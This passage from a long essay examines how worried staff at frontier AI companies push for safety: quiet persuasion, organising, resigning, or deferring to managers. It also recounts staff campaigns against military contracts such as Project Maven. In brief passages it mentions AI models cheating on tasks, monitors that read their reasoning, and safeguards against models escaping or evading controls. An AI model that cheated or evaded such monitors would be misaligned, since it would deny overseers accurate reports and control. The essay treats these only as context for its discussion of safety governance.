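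Rohin Shah is Nanda's manager and runs DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he advised Wiblin's listeners to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. The companies care about safety, he said, but a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to fluency in many languages, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage others. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. If Shah is right, a petition would do little about the main bottleneck, a shortage of people who can get a change into Gemini without breaking something else.

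### Whether to speak publicly

Ishual and Bagiński (2025) made a different case in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. They wrote that many people who join AI companies to reduce risk think the race to build AGI is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and would prefer a ban. They argued that these researchers should say so publicly, and explain that a saner world would agree not to build dangerous systems until it knew how to build them safely. They added that researchers could protect their standing at work by not calling the industry insane.

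Nanda replied in the comments that he would not do this. He expected that either nobody would notice his statement or it would annoy people at his company and reduce his influence there. He also doubted that governments would agree to a ban or carry one out well. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, which would also reduce the influence of colleagues who had said nothing. He wasn't worried about being fired, because a company that fired a safety researcher for speaking out would risk creating a martyr.

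Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a global halt, answered that policymakers were confused about the danger partly because people at AI companies never said they wanted the race to stop. He thought warning of serious risk was very different from asking governments to shut down every company, including one's own. Nanda pointed out that scientists as famous as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning of the danger, and said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, asked for such a shutdown. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought even a dozen respected people at one company would make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually its leaders, to voice such opinions.

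Public statements seem to have had more support than this exchange implies, given how many AI staff signed the pacing letter in July 2026. Nanda's estimate may still be right for a shutdown, which the letter did not ask for.

Nanda and Soares were closer on persuasion inside the company. Nanda liked the aim of changing opinion and suggested circulating a memo or posting examples of alarming model behaviour in popular internal channels. Soares agreed that this was probably better than a public statement for a low-profile researcher. They still disagreed about interviews. Nanda said that large companies let employees talk to journalists and podcasters only if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines, and that anyone who called for a halt in an interview would probably lose permission to give more. He considered this rule normal and interviews a small part of his own impact. Soares thought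 the rule misled the public, because listeners heard cheerful accounts of safety research and concluded that scientists had things under control. If researchers had to accept such a rule to keep their jobs, he leaned towards them leaving and giving the rule as the reason.

The consequences of speaking out seem to vary between companies. An Anthropic researcher wrote in the same discussion that they regularly expressed support for a global moratorium at work with little social penalty, but did not expect this to be true elsewhere. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being vaguely afraid to speak publicly at both companies, though in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to fear. Nanda knows DeepMind's managers better than Soares does, but people can easily overestimate a danger they have never tested.

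### How a safeguard becomes routine

Management researchers call this kind of persuasion issue selling. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the theory in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). Executives can attend to only a few of their organisation's problems, so people below them compete for their attention. A seller decides how to present an issue, for instance as a threat or an opportunity, and whether to propose a solution, act with allies, or raise the matter in private. Her reputation is at risk, and she may never raise an issue if she expects to look foolish.

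The 1993 paper had no data of its own. Dutton and colleagues later analysed 82 accounts of such attempts by hospital managers, who described presenting issues as business cases and tying them to executives' existing goals. The managers judged their own success, so the accounts are better evidence of what they believed worked than of what actually worked.

A researcher at an AI company who wants to stop a model from helping users with cyberattacks might start by looking for a method that other teams could tolerate. Nanda illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary "Golden Rule Gemini", in which engineers would find the concept of ethical behaviour inside the model and amplify it. This would take very little extra computation, but the engineers would have to change the heavily optimised code that many teams use to run the model, and each team would worry about its own product. A separate filter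 that reads only the model's output meets less resistance. Shah also finds filters outside the model much easier to update than the model.

The researcher then builds a working version and measures it. According to Nanda, the people responsible for a production model want to know whether a method solves a problem they care about, whether it harms performance, what it costs to run and how hard it is to install. Academic papers often neglect harm to performance. Suppose the model receives a billion requests a day, and 10,000 of them are attempts at cybercrime. The filter catches 90% of those but also blocks one in a thousand harmless requests. Each day it would block 9,000 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of blocked requests would be harmful. Few product managers would accept that. If she reduced the false alarms to one in a million harmless requests, the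 filter would block about 1,000 of them a day, and nine in ten blocked requests would be harmful.

A proposal can also fail because it costs too much to run. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if a monitor made Gemini twice as expensive to run, Google would need twice the budget. He suggests cheaper tools such as probes, which are small classifiers that use signals from inside the model.

A researcher with good figures still needs a manager's support, and it helps if another team wants the same tool for its own reasons. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a program that reads this reasoning can catch a model cheating on its tasks. A product team may want the program because cheating makes the product worse, while the safety team wants it to catch more dangerous behaviour later. Nanda also recommends handing over finished code for approval, because engineers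 are too busy to write it themselves based only on a promise that it will be useful.

A safeguard becomes routine when it no longer depends on the person who proposed it. If a monitor already runs every day, adding another check to it is a small request. Safety frameworks can also help, and Nanda likes them because they create "managed crises". DeepMind had said it would have safeguards against cyberattacks in place by a certain threshold, so when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early warning level before it, people had a reason to start developing them.

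Shah is warier of firm commitments, because researchers change their minds about what is safe. A few years ago, some wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so the models could help with the research. Shah says the prevailing opinion is now closer to the opposite, partly because a misbehaving model could use such writing to evade its safeguards. A safety team could fight hard to make a practice routine and later have to argue against it.

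Wiblin told Nanda that Beth Barnes of METR has doubted that technical people are well placed to do any of this. Building agreement among managers takes time and political skill, and machine-learning researchers spend most of their days on research. Nanda partly agreed. He said that at DeepMind a few senior people deal with the rest of the company, while most of the safety team supplies them with evidence and code. This lets people who dislike office politics contribute, but it makes a junior researcher's influence depend heavily on her boss, and the company could remove much of that influence by replacing that boss.

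### Ten people at a reluctant company

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) applied the same approach to an imaginary company that is much less friendly and in a great hurry. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which designs safeguards against AI systems that may be working against their developers. The company's leaders occasionally talk about the risks of AGI, but unlike ten of their employees, they don't take seriously the possibility that a model might pursue goals its developers never intended.

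The ten could gather evidence of danger to win over their colleagues, install safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, or try to build a more trustworthy model. They have very little influence, so keeping them on has to be easier for the company than firing them. Shlegeris concludes that their safeguards must use little computing power, perhaps 3% of the company's total, and be very easy for other teams to comply with, because he expects the company to remove anything that makes someone else's work harder. Outside researchers, who would greatly outnumber the ten, could help by designing methods that such a small team could install.

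Shah thought this was too optimistic. In the comments he wrote that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work, since even getting the necessary information means bothering them. He also questioned the computing budget. Ten people would be 1% of a research staff of 1,000, but he put their share of computing at about 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other teams'. He still thought they could do useful work with that much, and that other teams might put up with a system that reviewed the company's own use of its models after the fact. Another commenter replied that Shah was relying too heavily on his experience at Google, which has unusually complicated systems.

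The result also depends on who the ten are. Shah saw no reason to assume they would be especially well chosen, and a defender of the scenario conceded that some would need drive and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers. Readers suggested that the plan could also fail if the company stopped hiring people who worry about misalignment because they keep causing problems, or if it moved its most dangerous project to a small trusted group that excludes them. Either change would defeat the ten without an open argument, and they might not find out until it was too late to object.

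### What ethics staff and engineers report

Technology companies employed people to work on fairness and other ethical problems with AI before large language models became popular. These employees relied on much the same quiet methods, and in several studies, researchers asked them how well the methods worked.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, at 19 organisations. The team found participants partly through recommendations from earlier interviewees and excluded people who did only research. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 did so outside their official jobs. Participants most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some used that pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news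 outlet, found out about a problem.

In several cases in this study, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. This is stronger evidence that persuasion worked than a friendly meeting would be, because the company committed money and staff. But if managers were also afraid of journalists, private persuasion worked partly because other people were willing to criticise companies in public.

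For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff. The lead author did all the interviews, and the team also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Many people declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed some of the most restricted employees.

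The ethics staff found product teams mostly friendly and willing to help. They had trouble when their advice threatened a launch date, because product managers controlled the time and money and executives wanted frequent launches. Advice was easier to follow early in a project, but teams often asked for it after they had trained the model. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that harmful content would cost more money than limiting it, and never saw evidence that strong. Reorganisations also gave him three bosses in three months. They are a particular problem for people without formal authority, who lose the relationships they rely on to get things done.

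Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's About Power*, surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21, across five continents. They let participants name their own concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve the problems they noticed, because their positions were insecure or their employers had incentives to carry on. They recommend helping engineers build collective power, which is closer to Alexander's proposal than to Nanda's.

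All three studies relied on volunteers' accounts of their own experience, and none compared quiet persuasion with a campaign at a similar company. Most participants were also in a weaker position than leading AI safety researchers are now. Product managers want the skills of someone who can improve a frontier model, but they may think a social scientist asking for a fairness review offers only delay. The studies are a better guide to what happens to advocates without authority than to how much influence someone like Shah has.

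### The limits of quiet influence

Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who use the approach themselves. Nanda credits Shah with a large influence on DeepMind's safety decisions, but outsiders cannot check this because the conversations were private. Shah's praise for Redwood Research is more useful evidence because he is describing an influence on himself. He told Wiblin that DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but that Redwood's distinction between models a company can trust and models it cannot had helped him think about how to do it. But here outsiders persuaded a safety researcher who already agreed with much of what they wanted.

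It is especially hard to show that persuasion made a difference here, because a company might well have adopted a cheap safeguard that improves the product without being persuaded. Nanda would answer that this could have taken a very long time. Adopting a safeguard a year earlier could matter a great deal when models improve this quickly, but showing that persuasion sped up its adoption would require dated proposals and records of earlier refusals.

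Arguing that a safeguard is cheap also limits what an advocate can ask for. A manager can approve a filter that few customers notice, but a researcher who wants to postpone a profitable launch by three months cannot show that the delay would be cheap. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed said that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky and meant appealing to the leadership. Routine safeguards can partly solve this problem. Shah says DeepMind tests its models before every launch for behaviour such as inciting violence or helping users write suicide notes, and will not launch a model if the results are bad enough. Under such a rule, nobody has to ask executives for a delay as a personal favour. Safety staff would probably find it easier to get such a rule adopted when no particular launch was at stake.

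People who depend on goodwill may also start to moderate what they say. One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This is harmless if the team fixes the same problem under another name, but more serious if she stops mentioning problems she can't describe as product defects.

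Companies can encourage self-censorship without forbidding anything. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembered policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and who said this review affected which projects people were willing to take on. *Power and Play* (2024) describes an experiment in which three corporate teams and one activist team played a game designed to start discussions about AI ethics. Power within a team, and what its members considered within their scope, affected whether they were willing to criticise. The researchers thought such games were unlikely to change products, but might help critics find allies for later collective action.

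Advocates' beliefs may change along with their language. Nanda says he finds it a bit hard to hold very different views from the people around him, and he advises anyone who finds it at least as hard not to join a company with little interest in safety. A trusted adviser also has a reason to keep postponing a confrontation, because each warning may use up some of the credibility she may need for a more important one later. She could guard against this by writing down, well before a launch, which test results would make her object to it, and giving a copy to a colleague who will remind her.

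## Two cases against organising: leaving the company, and leaving decisions to its managers

Staff who organise and staff who persuade quietly both assume that worried researchers should work at frontier AI companies and try to influence what their employers do. Some critics think these researchers should not work there, because their work does more harm than their influence can undo. Others don't object to the jobs but think managers, directors and elected governments should decide company policy.

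### Why a worried researcher might leave

Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier AI company, and he has always told them no. Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned advanced AI could kill everyone. He gave his reasons in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, published in June 2025.

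Rogero's basic objection is that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that none of them is on course to control systems smarter than people. Joining a safety team doesn't avoid the problem, he argues, because safety research often leads to better products. He gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a company trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Many researchers regard this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Engineers can also take a test for dangerous abilities and try to make their models score higher on it. Rogero supports many kinds of safety research, but he would rather people did it at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, or worked on policy.

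Remmelt Ellen (2024) adds in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety staff make their employer look respectable, and that a well-known safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Ellen also complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board described posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, though some were in areas such as IT support. The charity removed one of the posts he flagged.

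Both men think the job can distort people's judgement. An employee spends long days with colleagues who mostly believe in the company's work, and may own shares in the company. Neither essay offers systematic evidence that this changes people's minds, though Nanda finds it a bit hard to disagree with everyone around him.

Rogero thinks people who take these jobs intending to warn the public if they see something alarming will probably fail. Companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a newcomer may never see it. Whistleblowers also get only one chance, because even an employer that cannot legally fire them can move them to harmless work. And there may never be a single event that would convince outsiders, so a would-be whistleblower may keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late. Rogero is just as pessimistic about changing a company's direction from within,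 because he thinks safety-minded staff have already tried this and lost to commercial incentives.

Organisers who spoke to Alexander for *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* recommend that employees who decide to leave first get advice from Psst, a non-profit that offers legal help to technology workers. An employee who threatens to quit might win a concession, and might attract more attention if she goes. Most departures seem to be quieter. In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, someone who had talked to many researchers after they left AI companies reported that most had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Most had not directly criticised their former employers. Another participant counted about six people who had called OpenAI reckless as they left. If Hirschman was right, managers learn little from the quiet departures.

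### What a company loses when cautious people leave

The online plea *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges staff at several AI companies to quit. One reader disagreed, despite believing there was a more than 50% chance that AI will kill everyone. The reader expected each person who quit to be replaced by someone almost as good at building AI but far less concerned about the danger, and thought worried employees would do better to stay until enough of them could press their bosses for a pause.

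80,000 Hours' own career guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is sceptical of this reasoning. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies cannot find enough good people, and someone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate. Leaving should therefore slow the company a little. The guide adds that there is a common-sense moral case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it.

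But a company can replace a researcher who leaves with someone similarly skilled who is less concerned about safety. If the replacement is 5% less productive and never questions a launch, the company loses little output but all of the objections the first researcher would have raised. This favours staying only if those objections would have changed something.

Her presence may also matter on ordinary days. She sees test results months before the public does, including results for models that are never released. Engineers who eat lunch with a worried colleague may take the danger more seriously than if they only read about it in the press. Even when managers ignore her, she can put her warnings in writing, and investigators could use that record later. The company also needs people who understand outside safety research well enough to apply it, although Rogero thinks the engineers who build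 the models could probably work from a good manual written by outsiders.

Readers of Rogero's essay tried to settle the disagreement with numbers. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of learning to control very capable AI, outside researchers would have an 80% chance given enough time, and only one of them needs to succeed. Assume for simplicity that the two chances are independent. If a new employee raises the company's chance by 0.01 percentage points, this matters only when the outsiders fail, which happens one time in five, so the overall chance of success rises by 0.002 percentage points.

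But her work also speeds up AI development, which leaves the outsiders less time. Lowering their chance matters whenever the company fails, which is four times in five. She therefore does more harm than good if she lowers it by more than 0.0025 points, a quarter of what she added to the company's chance. If the outsiders had started with only a 5% chance, she could lower it by almost 0.012 points before doing net harm.

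None of these numbers comes from evidence, but they help explain why sensible people disagree. People who think non-profits could solve the problem with a few more years will want researchers to leave, while those who think safety research requires the newest models, which the companies control, will want them to stay.

### Jobs that may be worth taking

80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It based its guide on three surveys of people it considers knowledgeable, and substantially updated it in August 2024. It argues that safety research, information security and some policy work may reduce the risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. It thinks most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and communications, mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. The guide advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust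 the company's leaders a great deal.

80,000 Hours also considers reasons why moving faster might not be so bad. If companies slow down now while the supply of computer chips keeps growing, AI could improve more suddenly later, leaving less time to react. An unusually responsible company might also do some good by staying ahead of careless ones. Despite these points, 80,000 Hours keeps its rule of thumb against work that mainly speeds up progress, though it thinks there are exceptions.

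The guide says that complaints and resignations probably won't make a difference in many cases and could backfire, and that changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. This advice would also help an organiser, since a threat to leave is more credible from someone who can afford to do it.

80,000 Hours has connections to the industry it assesses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The guide discloses this in a note about an article by Karnofsky that it recommends. It also criticises the companies' conduct at length, so the connection hardly discredits it, but a reader might want to compare its advice with that of someone without such ties.

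The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted much of the case against these companies but took a job at one anyway. In November 2025 he left a large grant-maker to help design the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and said that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. But he thought Anthropic did more good than harm, because it was unusually likely to share evidence of danger and support regulation. He also thought that some people did valuable safety work at companies that were harmful overall.

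As precautions, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic before joining that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself, and wished he were more confident that it would. One reader said he had made a full case for not taking the job and urged him to campaign for an international treaty instead. Another thought he had simply weighed the same arguments differently. His reasons depend heavily on how well this particular job suits him, so they are little help in judging whether a typical engineer should follow him.

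### Anthropic as a test of leaving

Anthropic is the best-known result of safety-minded staff leaving an AI company. Dario Amodei, then a vice-president at OpenAI, left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with former colleagues the next year. 80,000 Hours says seven staff left to start the company, and links their departure to differences over safety. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is very unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

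The founders could then set policies they could only have recommended at OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, an early example of a safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies over the following year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them, which is plausible, but METR had been promoting the same idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

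Anthropic's founding also gave OpenAI another competitor. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks, which became ChatGPT. Anthropic had held back an early version of Claude that year. If the report is right, the company that the cautious staff founded helped to speed up OpenAI before Anthropic had released anything.

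By 2023 Anthropic was less reticent. TechCrunch reported that year on a fundraising document in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Carlsmith notes that some early investors had the impression that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier. He thinks the company was sincerely reluctant and later changed course, which he distinguishes from breaking a promise.

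Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that one company slowing down by itself would achieve little, because rivals who don't believe in the danger would welcome a better chance of winning. OpenAI's leaders could make much the same argument to their own worried staff. Anthropic's founders gained control of a company by leaving OpenAI, but they still couldn't control the competition. Their employees later faced the same choice the founders had faced at OpenAI, and some, including Jacob Coxon, resigned.

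A fair test would compare this history with one in which the founders had stayed at OpenAI. Carlsmith feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he cautions that one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might have become influential critics inside OpenAI, and others might have left for universities or lost the same arguments again. Google would have been racing OpenAI in any case.

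Later departures have also moved safety researchers between companies. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024 and joined Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that a reputation for safety might help companies attract talent, which would give executives a commercial reason to listen to cautious staff. Such a reputation could also concentrate those staff at one company and leave the others with fewer critics, which Carlsmith considers a real drawback of his own move. Researchers who leave for a non-profit don't strengthen a competitor, but they give up their access to the newest models and their say in what the company does.

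### Why staff might leave policy to others

In a 1970 essay for The New York Times Magazine, the economist Milton Friedman argued that an executive who uses his company to pursue social goals is spending other people's money. The executive in effect taxes the shareholders, customers or workers and decides by himself how to use the proceeds, which Friedman considered a job for elected governments. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to employees, whom the owners did not appoint to run the company. Friedman accepted that a person's conscience might lead him to refuse to work for a particular company, or to leave his job, so he would probably have objected less to a researcher who resigned than to one who stayed and led a strike.

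Several technology executives have tried to keep politics out of the office. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told employees in 2020 that the company would not take up causes unrelated to its mission, and offered severance pay to anyone who disagreed. About 5% of employees accepted. After Basecamp, a small software company, banned political discussion on its internal systems in 2021, about a third of its staff left. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees in 2024 that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Such policies are harder to apply to AI safety, because whether a model is dangerous is a question about the company's product.

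Nobody outside the companies chose their researchers, who differ from most people in that they are highly paid, live mostly in a few cities and took jobs building a technology that many others fear. If they forced their employer to cancel a model that would have sped up medical research, patients could not vote them out or sue them. By contrast, directors have legal duties to the company, and voters can replace a government.

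Researchers also disagree with one another. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives are divided on whether to keep developing the most advanced models. A staff group that demanded a pause would therefore speak for only some of its colleagues. If it succeeded, others could use the same methods to demand a faster launch or the removal of a safeguard they considered patronising. Giving in to whichever group could threaten the most damage would not necessarily make the company safer.

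Even a well-informed employee lacks some of the information relevant to a company's decisions. An engineer who tests a model for hacking skills may not know what safeguards another team is preparing, what intelligence officials have told the chief executive about foreign rivals, or how soon a competitor will release something similar. Executives can also be wrong, but they receive more of this information.

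Some of the information has to stay secret. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help a terrorist, and a description of a company's defences could help a thief steal the model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the group is likely to act if even one member misjudges the benefits. Suppose that 100 employees each have a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that they should publish a dangerous document. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will publish it is about 87%.

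This supports strict rules against leaks but is a weaker objection to organising. Employees who must persuade colleagues before acting are less likely to follow one person's mistake. Secrecy rules can also give a company an excuse to punish its critics. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext.

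The question of democratic authority arises most directly in military work. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, argued in The Washington Post in 2019 that elected officials, not Silicon Valley, should settle such policy questions. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations because it would not allow every lawful use of its models. After OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, Sam Altman said he was surprised by how many people were debating whether an elected government or unelected private companies should have more power, and that he favoured the government.

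Karp and Altman both had contracts to defend, which is a reason for caution about their motives but doesn't refute their arguments. A better reply is that a supplier who turns down work has not taken over the government's decision. The Pentagon can buy from someone else or build its own system, and Congress can pass a law. Employees who refuse a project likewise leave the decision with their company, unless they are so hard to replace that their refusal stops the project. Researchers have leverage because they are scarce, but that scarcity also makes the charge of unelected power more serious.

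Hegseth objected to limits that Anthropic's management had set. If it is undemocratic for private citizens to limit what the state does, chief executives have no more right to do so than researchers. People who want staff to defer to managers therefore need another reason, such as the managers' wider knowledge or their duties to the owners.

### When only insiders know the facts

Nobody can hold managers or governments to account unless someone outside their circle knows what they are doing. Friedman assumed that companies would obey laws made by people who understood the harm companies could cause. Many of those laws don't exist yet for frontier AI, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. Current and former AI company employees wrote in an open letter in June 2024 that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold their employers to account.

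American politics in 2026 gave them some support. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes a passive Trump administration, an inactive Congress and a voluntary agreement that largely lets the companies police themselves. At a New York City Council hearing in October, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture, while company representatives testified that they were focused on safety. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the representatives to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, but that even 1% would be unacceptable. Without the former employees, the council would have had to rely on the companies' own account of how they worked. But the former employees also had views to promote, and a city council has little power to check either side.

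Directors can also be badly informed. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Before the directors removed Altman in 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent them a long memo about Altman's conduct that drew heavily on material from Mira Murati. The board was formally responsible for OpenAI but depended on senior staff to tell it what was happening there.

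This reply justifies some kinds of advocacy better than others. Researchers know more than the public about what a model did in a test, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Their knowledge is therefore a strong reason to demand that the company inform its board, regulators or independent evaluators, who could then make a better decision, but a weaker reason to impose their own decision by striking. An employee who believes a launch could kill many people may not want to wait for those institutions to act, particularly if she doubts they will, but she should expect others to ask why her judgement should prevail.

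Insiders will have less claim to speak for the public if outsiders can see the evidence. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of the July attack on Hugging Face, and in September it promised outside evaluators more access. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers it dismissed in October, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to such organisations. KJZZ reports that OpenAI denies punishing anyone for talking to them. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators may not know which records to ask for.

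## Staff campaigns over military and government contracts, 2018 to 2026

AI staff have campaigned against military contracts since 2018, long enough to see whether the concessions they won lasted. They usually named a particular contract, which makes the results easier to judge than those of most staff advocacy. The campaigners mostly object to what governments might do with AI. Many say little about the risk of humans losing control of AI, so their record is only a rough guide to what staff could achieve on that subject.

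### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that would pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage, because its analysts could not watch all the footage it collected. Google joined that year without telling most of its staff. Some employees found out and argued about it on an internal mailing list, and in March 2018 the news site Gizmodo reported the contract. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and that the work was not for offensive use.

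By Belfield's count, 3,000 employees signed an open letter in April. The total later neared 4,000. The signatories told Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project immediately. They also asked him to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Bloomberg later reported that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for sensitive military work.

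On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her remark is unusually good evidence that the staff campaign had influence, but the backlash also included bad press and a letter from more than a thousand academics. The contract was also easy to give up. Greene had told staff it was worth $9 million, though leaked emails showed that some of her colleagues hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

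A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Staff had therefore won most of what they asked for, but not a ban on all military work. Google had always described its part in Maven as non-offensive, so it is unclear whether the principles would have forbidden that work.

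In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The missing certifications alone might have led it to withdraw.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had ruled out, ending a weapons pledge that had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

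The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir. By March 2026 the system could help choose a target, plan an attack and carry it out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an estimate that Maven lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000, and identifies the AI model in the system as Anthropic's. Google's staff changed their employer's conduct for several years, but probably had much less effect on the Pentagon's capabilities.

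### Early research on the campaigns

Maven prompted several academics to ask why staff had won. Belfield studied examples of activism from 2013 to 2019 and conducted anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. He attributed staff success to the scarcity of AI researchers and their strong shared professional culture. Because he chose the examples to illustrate a range of tactics, they cannot show how often such campaigns fail.

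The theory behind Belfield's three-player model of military AI predicts that change is harder when there are more players, when they want very different things, or when each one is united. He thought Google's staff were fairly united in 2018 and wanted something quite different from what management and the government wanted. He also saw that the Pentagon and Silicon Valley might reach an agreement, and he wrote that the campaign had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" their relationship. The pause did turn out to be temporary. However, his model overstates the power of staff, who could only make a contract more trouble than it was worth, and managers could later reassess either the trouble or the contract's value.

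Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how widely researchers shared the protesters' views. In autumn 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% supported Google's decision to leave Maven and 9% opposed it. When asked about other researchers working on military uses of AI, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% on military logistics.

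The survey also asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on such work. For autonomous weapons, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign. Over Maven, more than 3,000 people signed the protest letter and about a dozen resigned. The figures are only loosely comparable, since Maven was not an autonomous weapon and threatening to resign is a smaller step than resigning. Still, people answering a hypothetical question have no salary at stake. Respondents were also more likely to be academics than non-respondents were, so the results may be less representative of staff at large companies.

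For *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) searched news archives for collective action by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. They found over 300 cases, 58% of them at seven American companies. Only 25 of the cases involved AI, and ten of those were protests against specific corporate contracts. The archive contains only actions that reached the press, mostly the English-language press. It therefore omits complaints that stayed private, whether managers ignored them or dropped the contract.

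The two researchers used these cases to build a model of how a company handles a reported harm. Somebody identifies the harm, management decides whether it counts as a harm under the company's rules, and the company responds. Workers turn to collective action when they dispute what happened at one of these steps. They may claim a say because the system affects them directly, because they built it, or because they know it better than anyone else. The Maven protesters relied mainly on the second reason, arguing that people should have some control over how their work is used. That argument is harder to make when a company sells general-purpose computing or a general-purpose model, because few employees can point to a part they built for the military.

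### Project Nimbus

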